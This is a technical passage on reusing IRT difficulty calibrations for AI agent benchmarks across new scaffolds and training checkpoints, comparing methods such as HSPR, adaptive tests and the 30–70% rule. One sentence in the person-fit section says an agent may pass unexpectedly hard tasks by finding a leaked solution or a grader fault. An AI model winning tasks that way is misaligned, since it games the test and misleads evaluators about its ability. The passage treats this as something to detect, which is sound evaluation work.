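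To compare scaffolds, an evaluator needs to link them through shared models. If model A ran with scaffolds X and Y, and model B with Y and Z, the abilities of both models and all three scaffolds can go on one scale. But these four agents have four free ability parameters, so adding model and scaffold ability fits them perfectly even if the additive assumption is wrong. Running B with X as well lets the evaluator check whether moving from X to Y changes both models' ability by the same amount. N agents built from M models and S scaffolds provide at least N − M − S + 1 such checks. Krsteski and Meyer's 497 agents, with 216 models and 90 scaffolds, provide at least 192.

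Estimating task-specific shifts requires results from several models, each run with both scaffolds, because one model's shifts may not hold for others, as with the memory limit on `bn-fit-modify`.

A scaffold's effect can also be confounded with the difficulty of a whole benchmark. In the combined fit by Ge and colleagues, the average difficulty is −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. The models on SWE-bench Pro all used one scaffold, so the gap of 1.28 logits to SWE-bench Verified is correct only if that scaffold is equally good on both. Hardy and colleagues estimated that a scaffold's effect varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.69 logits, so a good part of the gap could come from the scaffold. The gap to GSO is probably too large to explain this way.

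## How well old calibrations predict results for new scaffolds and agents

The most direct way to judge an old calibration is to use it to predict results that the evaluator already has:

1. Freeze the old difficulties and discriminations.
2. Run the whole benchmark with several agents in the new configuration.
3. Estimate each agent's ability from a small part of its results, as if it had only taken a short test.
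4. Predict its full score from that ability and the old parameters.
5. Compare the prediction with the actual full score.

This measures the error in the number the evaluator wants to report, but it doesn't show which tasks changed in difficulty. Researchers usually simulate this with existing data by leaving some agents out of the calibration and treating them as new.

### Three measures of error

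*Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, measures whether the predictions put the agents in the right order, and equals 1 if the order is perfect. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the error, here in percentage points of the full score. *R²* compares the errors with the differences between agents:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the actual scores}}$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than giving every agent the average.

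Suppose five agents score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and every prediction is 10 points too high. The rank correlation is 1, the mean absolute error is 10 points and R² is 0.5. If the agents had scored 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%, the same errors would give an R² of −11.5. A low R² can therefore mean that the predictions are bad or that the agents' scores are close together.

If an evaluator predicts scores in the new configuration from abilities measured in the old one, a uniform shift in difficulty worsens R² and the mean absolute error, but the ranking stays the same. If each agent instead takes a short test in the new configuration, its ability estimate will include the shift, and none of the three measures should get worse.

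A short test's score agrees with the full score partly because the full score includes the short test. If every agent's result on each of 50 tasks were a coin toss, scores on 21 of the tasks would still correlate at about 0.65 with scores on all 50. A stricter check compares the predictions with results on only the tasks outside the short test. The full ranking is also partly chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared pairs of runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and could not statistically tell which run was better for 40% of pairs on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 68% on CORE-Bench Hard.

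### Holding out whole scaffolds

Ndzomga tested short versions of eight agent benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds in total. For each split of the data, a selection method picked tasks using only the training agents' results. A regression then weighted the selected tasks to predict the held-out agents' scores on the full benchmark.

| Held-out agents | Rank correlation, best method | R², best method | R², average over methods |
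|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| One agent, with training only on agents that share its scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| The next agent submitted | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A random 20% of agents | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

"Best" is somewhat optimistic because it uses the selection method that worked best on each benchmark, chosen after the results were known. Ndzomga concludes that a new scaffold makes score predictions less accurate but leaves rankings mostly intact.

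The last row casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. A random 20% of agents usually includes scaffolds that also appear in the training data, yet R² is even lower than for unseen scaffolds, so something other than the scaffold must be able to lower R² a lot.

One possible explanation is that the test groups are small. Seven of the eight benchmarks have only 13 to 38 agents, so a 20% sample contains about three to eight. Agents in small groups often have similar scores, which lowers R² even if the prediction errors stay the same. For example, if scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points and prediction errors had a standard deviation of 5, R² would be about 0.89 in a very large group, but would average 0.82 over groups of eight and 0.72 over groups of five.

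The amount of training data also differs. The same seven benchmarks have only two scaffolds each, so holding out a scaffold can remove around half the agents, while holding out a single agent removes almost no data. (One of the seven, USACO, is excluded from the scaffold test because all but one of its agents use the same scaffold.) The fall in R² from 0.90 to 0.65 therefore reflects both an unfamiliar scaffold and a much smaller training set.

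The regression can also fail when the tasks' relative difficulties hold. Suppose half the tasks in a bank have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 2, and the short test contains only the easier half. Under the Rasch model, an agent of ability 0 passes 50% of the short test and 31% of the bank, and an agent of ability 1 passes 73% and 50%. If a better scaffold then makes every task 2 logits easier for the second agent, it passes 95% of the short test and 84% of the bank. A straight line through the first two results predicts only 68% for the bank. The Rasch model with the old difficulties predicts 84%, because the shift was uniform. Ndzomga used pass rates and estimated no IRT parameters, so a low R² in that study isn't evidence that a scaffold changed the relative difficulty of tasks.

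The high rank correlations compare each agent's score on the short test with its own score on the full benchmark, both obtained with the same scaffold. A model that does badly with that scaffold does badly on both, so the correlations don't show whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga explains the correlations by supposing that a new scaffold changes scores roughly linearly, with a positive slope, which preserves their order, and that it can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under the tool-calling scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a second scaffold, and came last under a third. These runs are too few to establish a reversal, but even if reversals were common, a short test could still have a rank correlation near 1 with the full benchmark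 under every scaffold.

### The 30–70% rule

Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed, reasoning that these carry the most Fisher information. Every agent takes the same tasks, so the rule needs no ability estimates or adaptive test. It removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. SciCode had only four tasks in that range, too few for the rule to work.

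When whole scaffolds were held out, the rule's rank correlations ranged from 0.896 on SWE-bench Verified Mini to 0.984 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The next table shows averages over all split types and adds random selections of about the same number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | 30–70% rule | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
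| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| τ-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 |

The rule clearly beats an average random selection on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the only benchmark with more than two scaffolds, it does no better. Random selection achieves a correlation of 0.980 on Terminal-Bench without using any information about past difficulty, so most of the rule's high correlation there isn't evidence that task difficulties are stable.

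Wider bands preserve the ranking better but remove fewer tasks. In a later check, Ndzomga found an average correlation of about 0.98 for a 10–90% band, which removes roughly 30% of tasks, and 0.95 for the 30–70% band, which removes about 60%. Srinivasan and Menzies found that estimating the cost of a full SWE-bench run from medium-difficulty tasks underestimates it by 20.4%.

The raw pass rate on the selected tasks is a poor estimate of the full score, because the rule selects tasks with pass rates near 50%. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, tried a version of the rule on SWE-bench Pro, keeping the 10% of tasks closest to a 50% pass rate. The order of the agents was nearly right, with about 98% of pairs in the correct order (*Kendall's τ* = 0.967), but the estimates of their full scores were off by an average of 22.8 percentage points. A regression on the same results cut the error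 to 3.4 points but made the ranking less accurate, lowering τ to 0.868.

### One agent's difficulties applied to five others

An experiment by She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, comes closer to reusing an IRT calibration. They studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose developers repeatedly test it on 519 questions. They estimated a Rasch difficulty for each question from 287 runs of this agent, then applied those difficulties unchanged to 299 runs from five other families of agents with different scaffolds, test systems, tools and model settings.

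To make a short test of k questions, She and Lin sorted the full set by difficulty, divided it into k groups, and took the middle question of each. They then estimated the full score in two ways. The first weights each answer by the size of its group. The second blends the first estimate with a Rasch prediction for the questions not asked, giving the prediction less weight if it did poorly on earlier runs.

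With 200 questions, the blended estimate had an average error of 1.47 percentage points on the new families, compared with 1.86 for a random selection of 200 questions. Its error on later runs of the original agent was 1.40 points. With 50 questions, the errors were about 4.1 points for the blended estimate on the new families, 4.7 for random selection and 3.3 for the blended estimate on the original agent. The blended estimate beat random selection at 11 of the 12 test lengths and was slightly worse at 350 questions (1.01 points versus 0.99).

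The results are more mixed for the individual families:

| Family | Runs | Error with old calibration, 200 questions | Error with random questions | Test lengths where the calibration did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 1.67 points | 1.97 points | 3 of 12 |
| B | 146 | 1.46 | 1.81 | 1 of 12 |
| C | 56 | 1.15 | 1.80 | 1 of 12 |
| D | 34 | 1.67 | 2.05 | 4 of 12 |
| E | 12 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 5 of 12 |

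With 50 questions, the error for Family D was 5.65 points, compared with 5.16 for random selection. For Family E, it was 5.54 points, compared with 4.20. Family E had only 12 runs, so a few unusual ones could explain its gap.

She and Lin conclude that the Rasch model captured something about the questions that holds across agents. Their results support this, but the benefit was smaller on the new families. Averaged over the 12 test lengths, the calibrated test's error was 21% lower than random selection's on the original agent and 13% lower on the new families. The exact difficulties also contributed little. With 200 questions, the simple weighted estimate had an error of 1.49 points on the new families, compared with 1.47 for the blended estimate. The weighted estimate uses the difficulties only to spread the test over easy and hard questions, so it can tolerate large errors in individual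 values.

An adaptive test relies much more heavily on those values, and the study by She and Lin didn't include one on the new families. The study also used only one company's questions, and only one set of them at each test length.

A high rank correlation across all runs can hide poor ranking within a family. With 200 questions, the rank correlation was about 0.96 over all 299 runs but only 0.51 within Family A, even though the average error there was small. The runs in that family probably had similar scores, so errors of one or two points were enough to scramble their order. For a developer comparing versions of one agent, the correlation within the family matters more.

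### Predicting scores on four versions of SWE-bench

Chen and colleagues compared several methods on SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks), Verified (500), Full (2,294) and Pro (730), using the results that Duan and colleagues had collected. Each new agent attempted 10% of the tasks. The average errors are in percentage points:

| Method | Lite | Verified | Full | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate on random tasks | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
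| Tasks spread over easy and hard | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Tasks with pass rates near 50%, plus regression | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Adaptive test adapted from Li and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Duan and colleagues | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| HSPR | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The method by Chen and colleagues, Hierarchical Score Posterior Recovery (HSPR), treats the old parameters as a first guess that the new agent's results can correct. It puts tasks in the same group if every agent in the calibration had the same result on all of them. If the old parameters predict a pass rate of p for a group, the new agent's own rate q is a draw from a beta distribution with that average:

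$$q \sim \text{Beta}(cp,\ c(1-p)), \qquad c = \frac{\kappa}{p(1-p)}$$

A smaller κ allows a bigger departure from the old prediction. With κ = 1 and p = 50%, one failure lowers the expected pass rate on the rest of the group to 40%, before any change in the agent's estimated ability. HSPR usually chooses next the task that should most reduce uncertainty in the full score.

This resembles a task-specific shift that all tasks in a group share, so it could in principle help with a new scaffold, but the evidence so far is weak. Removing the group correction raised the average error over the four benchmarks from 1.66 to 1.81 points, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Nearly all the benefit came from SWE-bench Full, whose 2,294 tasks form only about 276 groups. On Verified, where 500 tasks form 426 groups, one result gives little information about other tasks.

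HSPR's lead over the other IRT methods is also uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, HSPR was significantly better than the adaptive test only on Pro, and was not significantly better than the method of Duan and colleagues on any benchmark. Duan and colleagues reported errors of 4.5, 4.3, 4.8 and 2.9 points for their method at the same test length. These differ from the errors reported for it in the HSPR comparison, and on three of the four benchmarks the difference is larger than HSPR's lead. The cause is unclear.

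The adaptive test failed on Pro, where its average error was twice that of a raw pass rate on random tasks and its τ was only 0.398. Each Pro calibration used only 10 or 11 agents to estimate four parameters per task, which is very little data. The lack of agents can't fully explain the failure, though, because the adaptive test did well on SWE-bench Full with equally small calibrations.

None of these results covers a truly new scaffold. Chen and colleagues divided the agents into four groups and held out each group in turn, so the calibration could include other agents with the same base model or a related scaffold. Those agents would already have moved the estimated difficulties towards the values for the held-out agent's scaffold. The errors of one or two points therefore apply to new agents built from fairly familiar models and scaffolds, much like the held-out model-and-scaffold pairs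 in the study by Ge and colleagues. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes of model family or scaffold remain untested.

On Pro, 37% of the tasks had never been passed by any calibration agent, and the held-out agents passed only about 2% of these. HSPR almost never selected them (0.02% of its test tasks), which was sensible for these agents. But if a new scaffold added a tool that made many of them solvable, the test would still almost never include one and could badly underestimate the full score.

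### Choosing which agents to hold out

Leaving out one agent at a time is common because it uses the data efficiently. *cua-speedrun* (2026), for example, used this method to check a short benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. But the split should match how the evaluator plans to use the calibration.

| Planned use | Agents to hold out |
|---|---|
| A new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold | One agent at a time |
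| Known models in a new scaffold | Every agent with one scaffold, including its close variants |
| A new model in a known scaffold | Every agent with one model, or one model family |
| A new model in a new scaffold | Agents with a chosen scaffold and chosen models, after removing all other agents that share either |
| A much stronger agent | The strongest agents |

Predicting results for a held-out scaffold is probably a harder test of the calibrated difficulties than predicting them for a held-out model. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, apart from average differences in performance, results on individual tasks depend more on the scaffold than on the model.

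The strictest splits require a lot of data. Suppose ten models have each run with four scaffolds, giving 40 agents. Holding out one scaffold leaves 30 agents for calibration and 10 for the test. To test a new scaffold and new models together, an evaluator might hold out that scaffold and five of the models. That would leave only 15 agents for calibration and 5 for the test. The other 20 would be unusable because they share either the scaffold or a model with the test agents.

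Each of these splits needs a control of the same size, which Ndzomga's comparison lacks. In the example with one scaffold held out, the evaluator should also hold out 10 agents at random, recalibrate on the other 30, and repeat many times. If the errors are as large as when the scaffold is held out, the loss comes from having fewer agents, not from the unfamiliar scaffold.

A method that relies on old calibrations should predict results at least as well as a random selection of tasks, which needs no calibration. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested several methods on ordinary questions with models outside the range used for fitting. The raw pass rate on a random 10% of the questions beat every method that relied on past results except one, which uses a statistical correction for errors in its predictions and wasn't clearly better than the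 raw pass rate. When a new scaffold makes agents much stronger than those in the calibration, an evaluator should expect a similar risk that methods using the old calibration will do worse than a random sample.

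## Running an adaptive test in a new configuration

An adaptive test is only accurate if the old difficulties still roughly hold. The first tasks in a new configuration should therefore test the calibration as well as the agent:

1. Compare the new configuration record with the old one, and mark the tasks that the change could affect.
2. Run each task's official solution through the new harness, without a model. If the grader rejects it, no agent can pass, so remove the task from the test.
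3. Set a starting estimate of the agent's ability, with a wide margin of uncertainty.
4. Run about 20 anchor tasks, spread from easy to hard, and a few tasks of each type that the change could affect.
5. Check whether the results fit the old difficulties. If they don't, switch to one of the fallbacks below.
6. Choose further tasks by Fisher information, while keeping a balance of task types.
7. After each result, update the ability and its standard error, with an allowance for task-specific shifts.
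8. Stop when the standard error reaches its target or the money runs out.
9. Report the ability, the standard error, both configurations, the tasks used and any signs of misfit.

The tasks removed in step 2 still count as failures in a predicted full score. If 20 of 500 tasks are impossible and the agent is predicted to pass 60% of the other 480, its predicted score is 57.6%. Running the official solutions uses no model tokens, but it won't reveal tasks that are impossible because the agent has lost a tool it needs for them. The evaluator has to find those tasks by comparing the records.

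### The starting estimate

If the model and the scaffold both have earlier runs, the sum of their abilities is a natural starting estimate. Ge and colleagues tested this in their trial with 30 held-out model-scaffold pairs on SWE-bench Verified. They set the uncertainty of the starting estimate to the typical error of such predictions for held-out agents, and compared three strategies:

| Strategy | Starting estimate | Choice of tasks |
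|---|---|---|
| Random | 0, with a standard deviation of 3 logits | Random |
| Adaptive | 0, with a standard deviation of 3 logits | Most information |
| Adaptive with known parts | Model ability plus scaffold ability | Most information |

The third strategy's initial error of 0.79 logits could make a 50% chance of success look like 69% or 31%. Its early advantage over random testing was equivalent to about ten runs, or $33 at the median cost of $3.26 per run used earlier, and had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

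Ge and colleagues used only familiar models and scaffolds. They also measured the short test's error against the ability estimated from the full benchmark, using the same task difficulties for both tests. If a scaffold had made some tasks harder, both tests would have used the wrong difficulties for them. The trial shows how quickly a short test approaches the full test's estimate, but not whether that estimate is right for a new scaffold.

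An overconfident starting estimate of an agent's ability can badly distort the result of an adaptive test. In the Rasch model, a starting estimate with standard deviation s carries as much weight as results from 4/s² evenly matched tasks, meaning tasks the agent has a 50% chance of passing. That is one task if s is 2 logits and 16 tasks if s is 0.5. Suppose the old runs suggest an ability of 1.5, but a tighter time limit has lowered it to 0. After 20 evenly matched tasks, the estimate would still be about 0.7 with s = 0.5, but about 0.1 with s = 2. For a new configuration, the larger s is a precaution with little downside.

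### Why the first tasks should cover a wide range

Choosing tasks by information alone can be worse than choosing them at random. She and Lin tested this on 287 later runs of their data-analysis agent. The table gives the average error in the predicted full score, in percentage points:

| Questions asked | Random | Fixed set, spread over difficulties | Adaptive, Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
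| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The adaptive test did worse than random selection up to 75 questions, but was the best of the three methods from 200 questions onward. The same agent supplied the calibration data and these results, so a major change of scaffold can't explain the poor results on short tests. A more likely cause is that a single ability score is too crude a summary of this agent's results. An adaptive test that modelled several abilities beat random selection at every length, with an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions.

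This is compatible with the results on SWE-bench Verified, because Ge and colleagues measured the error in ability, while She and Lin measured the error in the full score, which also depends on the predictions for all the questions the test left out. Duan and colleagues report that, with coding agents, choosing tasks purely for information tends to select very hard tasks that resemble each other, which makes the predicted full score less accurate. They instead group tasks by past pass rate and choose the most informative ones within each group.

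Very short adaptive tests can work when a benchmark measures something narrow. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated scores on three safety benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. Such short tests are less likely to work as well for a bank of agent tasks that need coding, web research and long planning.

### Running a known model first

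Before testing a new model in the new configuration, the evaluator should also, if possible, run a model there that already has known results. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026), which presents a method for choosing a few coding tasks for comparing versions of one agent, shows how far old results can be from new ones. Conn used published DeepSWE runs with mini-SWE-agent to choose eight tasks and to convert partial results on them into an estimated full score, then ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same tasks in Codex.

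| Reasoning effort | Estimated score, mini-SWE-agent | Estimated score, Codex | Cost, mini-SWE-agent | Cost, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5% | 20.4% | $0.13 | $0.32 |
| Medium | 19.4% | 45.5% | $0.38 | $1.34 |
| High | 53.3% | 56.3% | $2.04 | $3.00 |

The conversion is linear, so it can give a score below zero. The gap between the scaffolds ranged from 3 to 26 points, so no single correction in percentage points would work. The exact gaps are uncertain because Conn ran each task only once in Codex. A repeat of the low-effort run with nothing changed scored 14.8%, and the high-effort run came from an earlier setup with fewer checks.

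The gaps show that the old results would have poorly predicted the agent's ability and the budget. They don't show that the tasks' relative difficulties changed, since a scaffold that helped equally on every task would also raise the scores. A first run can also show that the tasks are too easy or too hard. In an earlier pilot at high effort, Luna passed 97–100% of the target tests on five of six tasks and none on the sixth, which left almost no room to measure an improvement.

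### Balancing task types and costs

An adaptive test needs a balanced mix of task types because a new configuration often affects one type more than others. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial test can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. A simple remedy is to give each type the same share of the test as it has in the bank. If a tenth of the bank needs a browser, a 40-task test should include four browser tasks. At each step, the evaluator picks the type furthest below its share, then the most informative task of that type.

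*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) supports this approach. *Category partition*, a software-testing method that divides cases into categories and samples from each, was one of the best at estimating success rates in the paper's comparison of selection methods on ten benchmarks. The study also found that limiting the number of tasks isn't equivalent to limiting spending, because the cost depends on which tasks are chosen.

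An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore choose tasks by information per dollar. A task with a 50% chance of success provides 0.25 units of information, and one with an 80% chance provides 0.16. If the first costs $8 and the second $2, the second provides more than twice as much information per dollar. But cheap tasks are often short, and a test of mostly short tasks could miss a change in context management that affects only long tasks. Treating long tasks as a separate type with its own share of the test avoids this.

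### Adding task-specific shifts to the standard error

The usual standard error assumes that the old difficulties are exactly right. To allow for task-specific shifts γ, suppose that they are independent with a standard deviation of τ logits, and that the agent attempts each of J tasks R times, with a chance of success near 50%.

Each run then provides 0.25 units of information, so chance adds a variance of about 4/R to what one task shows about the agent's ability. The task's shift adds τ², however often the agent repeats the task. Averaging over J tasks divides both by J, which gives

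$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 4/R}{J}}$$

The formula that Hardy and colleagues use for the reliability of complete agents has the same structure, because it divides the task-by-scaffold variance by the number of tasks. This is what the formula gives for τ = 0.8:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Usual standard error | With shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
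| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

When each task is run once, the shifts hardly matter because chance causes much more of the error. Repeating the tasks reduces the error from chance but not from the shifts, so no number of repeats can bring the standard error on these 20 tasks below 0.18. An evaluator who can do 100 runs should therefore use 100 different tasks, unless repeats serve another purpose, such as measuring how consistent the agent is.

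The stopping rule should use the larger standard error, which accounts for shifts in task difficulty. Without shifts, an evaluator needs 45 tasks to reach a standard error of 0.3 logits. That rises to 52 tasks with τ = 0.8, and to 69 with τ = 1.46, the value implied by Hardy and colleagues' estimates for a switch between two scaffolds. Ignoring the shifts is a bigger problem when each task is run several times. With five runs per task, an evaluator using the usual formula would stop after nine tasks, when the standard error with τ = 0.8 is 0.40 logits.

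Li and colleagues give an example of a standard error that is too small, although in their case the models changed. They stopped their adaptive test on ARC, a set of science questions, at a standard error of 0.1, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.08. The average error was 0.084 on randomly held-out models, but 0.126 when they calibrated with models released before May 2024 and tested later ones.

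It's best to estimate τ from paired runs in the old and new configurations, because a value from another study may be far off. Even changes of the same kind can shift difficulties by very different amounts. Dhar and colleagues found that the difficulty of MMLU questions shifted by an average of 1.05 logits between English and Spanish, but by 2.67 between English and Swahili.

The formula also fails if the shifts in difficulty have a common cause, such as a worse browser. Every browser task then has the same shift, so adding tasks in the same mix doesn't reduce the error. The predicted full score stays close to the actual one if browser tasks make up the same share of the test as of the task bank.

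### Signs that the old difficulties don't fit

If an agent fails easy tasks and passes hard ones, the calibrated difficulties may no longer hold. This pattern is hard to notice in the adaptive part of the test, where the agent has about an even chance on every task and neither result is surprising. The anchor tasks are much more useful for detecting it because they range widely in difficulty.

Suppose an agent should have a 90% chance on each of five easy anchors and a 10% chance on each of five hard ones. One agent passes all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and another passes three easy and two hard. Both passed five tasks, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability. To tell them apart, psychologists use *person-fit* statistics such as

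$$l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)}}$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the agent's results, and E(ℓ) and Var(ℓ) are its mean and variance if the difficulties are right. The value is 1.05 for the first agent and −3.16 for the second.

As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains, Snijders showed in 2001 that l_z doesn't follow a standard normal distribution when the ability is itself an estimate, and derived a correction. With so few tasks, it's easy to calculate the probability directly. Of all agents that fit the Rasch model and pass five of these ten anchors, about 1.2% would fail at least two easy ones. This is still a warning, but a much weaker one than the standard normal distribution would imply, since it puts the probability of an l_z this low at less than 0.1%.

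*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) used a similar statistic for language models on medical questions, with −1.96 as the cutoff. It flagged models at every level of accuracy, so a normal total score doesn't rule out an abnormal pattern of answers. In most of the flagged cases among weak models, the model had correctly answered three or more questions that fewer than 20% of models got right. An agent with such a pattern may have found a leaked solution or a fault in the grader, so the evaluator should read the logs of the tasks it unexpectedly passed.

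Failures may also cluster by tool or by task length. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks of equal difficulty and passes 9 of the 12 command-line tasks but only 1 of the 8 browser tasks. If task type made no difference, an agent with ten passes would pass at most one browser task about 1% of the time. This check also works in the adaptive part of the test. The evaluator should choose the groups beforehand from the configuration records, because some of the many possible groupings will look unusual by chance.

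The anchors may also give inconsistent ability estimates. To check, the evaluator can split 20 anchors into two sets with similar ranges of difficulty and estimate the ability from each. If one set gives −0.5 and the other 1.7, with standard errors of 0.7, the gap of 2.2 logits is more than twice its own standard error of 1.0. The difficulties in at least one set have probably changed, but the results don't show which set. With only 20 anchors, this check can detect only large inconsistencies.

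None of these signs proves that the configuration is responsible, because the new model may have unusual strengths. If models with known results fail the same tasks in the new configuration, the configuration is the more likely cause.

### What to do about misfit

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Poor results on one type of task | Re-estimate the difficulties of that type |
| Easy failures and hard passes with no clear pattern | Give all agents the same tasks and report only their ranks |
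| Anchors that disagree | Run the full benchmark |

To re-estimate only some tasks, the evaluator can use a procedure from computerized exams. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) describes the simplest version, Stocking's Method A (1988). The evaluator estimates abilities from the trusted tasks, treats them as exact, and fits each suspect task separately. If 16 models each attempt a task once with an even chance of passing, the new difficulty has a standard error of about 0.5 logits. Treating the abilities as exact biases the estimated discrimination towards zero, so with few models it's safer to keep the old discrimination and re-estimate only the difficulty. Until the suspect tasks are re-estimated, the evaluator should leave them out of the ability estimate and say so in the report.

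Ranking agents by the number of tasks they pass does not require the old difficulty estimates, but every agent must attempt the same tasks, so the evaluator cannot choose tasks adaptively. The ranks apply only to that set of tasks in that configuration. Small gaps are weak evidence that one agent is better, because two equally good agents that each have a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks will typically differ by two or three passes.

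A full run is the safest choice when the decision depends on a fixed threshold. The researchers She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any material change to the models, prompts, tools or execution system, and running the full benchmark periodically to check the short test's estimate. If a full run is too expensive, a random sample of tasks can estimate the full score without using task difficulties. About 217 tasks drawn at random from a bank of 500 give an estimate within 5 percentage points of the full score, with 95% confidence.

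If the plan includes repeated runs, the evaluator can also save money by stopping some of them early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that needs no earlier calibration. It stops repeating a task once the task's estimated success rate is precise enough, and stops a whole group of tasks once the group's average is precise enough. In nine trials on ordinary benchmarks, with about 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, it would have saved 57–97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would save much less on a benchmark that runs each agent task only once.

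Early stopping is riskiest when success is rare, as it may be in tests for dangerous capabilities. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of its uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop. This leaves more time for a rare success to appear.

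## Reusing a calibration across checkpoints during training

A developer can test every checkpoint of a model in the same configuration, so new tools or limits can't change the task difficulties, but how the model uses that configuration changes during training. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to repair software by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass. Over 126 training steps in the scaffold OpenHands, the average number of files the model examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. The share of runs in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%.

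If the configuration stays fixed during training, any error in a task's old difficulty is the same at every checkpoint, so most of the error cancels when two checkpoints attempt the same tasks. This doesn't work with an adaptive test, because it gives later checkpoints harder tasks. Suppose the configuration lacks a browser, which makes the tasks that need one 1.5 logits harder than in the calibration. If no easy tasks need a browser but half of the hard ones do, the early checkpoint's ability estimate is right and the later one's is 0.75 logits too low. A true gain of 2 logits is then measured as 1.25.

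### Early checkpoints that can't use the tools

An early checkpoint may be able to fix a bug but write its commands in a format the scaffold can't parse. If it writes parseable commands in only half of its runs, it can't pass even the easiest task more than 50% of the time. An adaptive test will keep lowering the checkpoint's ability estimate and choosing easier tasks. When the model later learns the format, its estimated ability jumps, even if it has learned nothing new about software.

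If a single unreadable command ends the run, the highest possible pass rate is lower on long tasks. With 98% of commands readable, 82% of 10-step runs avoid an unreadable command but only 30% of 60-step runs do, so long tasks seem to have become harder relative to short ones. To check whether format is the problem, the evaluator can rerun the checkpoint on the same tasks with a more forgiving parser, the part of the scaffold that reads the model's commands. If the checkpoint now passes the easy tasks, the format caused the earlier failures, but if its commands run and it still fails, its ability is low.

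Du and colleagues report related failures, though not from ordinary early checkpoints. In one training run, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the parser didn't match the model's tool calls. In another, the success rate on held-out tasks fell from 23.0% to 1.4% as the model stopped calling tools and wrote shell commands in its ordinary text instead. In a third, the score fell from 55.6% to 15.0% because of faults in setting up the tasks, and only 60 of 172 attempts reached the grader. Someone who saw only passes and failures would infer low or falling ability in all three cases.

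*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a less extreme example. Before reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 18.1% on office-style tasks across 18 custom scaffolds, many of which had renamed tools or useless extra ones, and scored 33.9% in Claude Code. After training in another custom scaffold, it averaged 37.3% across the 18 scaffolds and scored 39.0% in Claude Code, gains of about 1.0 and 0.2 logits. Perhaps the untrained model struggled with the unfamiliar tools, but average scores can't show how often it failed to call one.

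### Reinforcement learning in a single scaffold

A model trained in one scaffold may learn habits that help only there. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) both give this as a reason to train in several scaffolds. In the fixed configuration, the gain from such habits is a real increase in the agent's ability $\theta_{mc}$, and the task difficulties can stay as they are. The evaluator's only mistake would be to assume that the model will be equally good in other scaffolds.

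Running an early and a late checkpoint in both the training scaffold X and a second scaffold Y would show whether the gain carries over:

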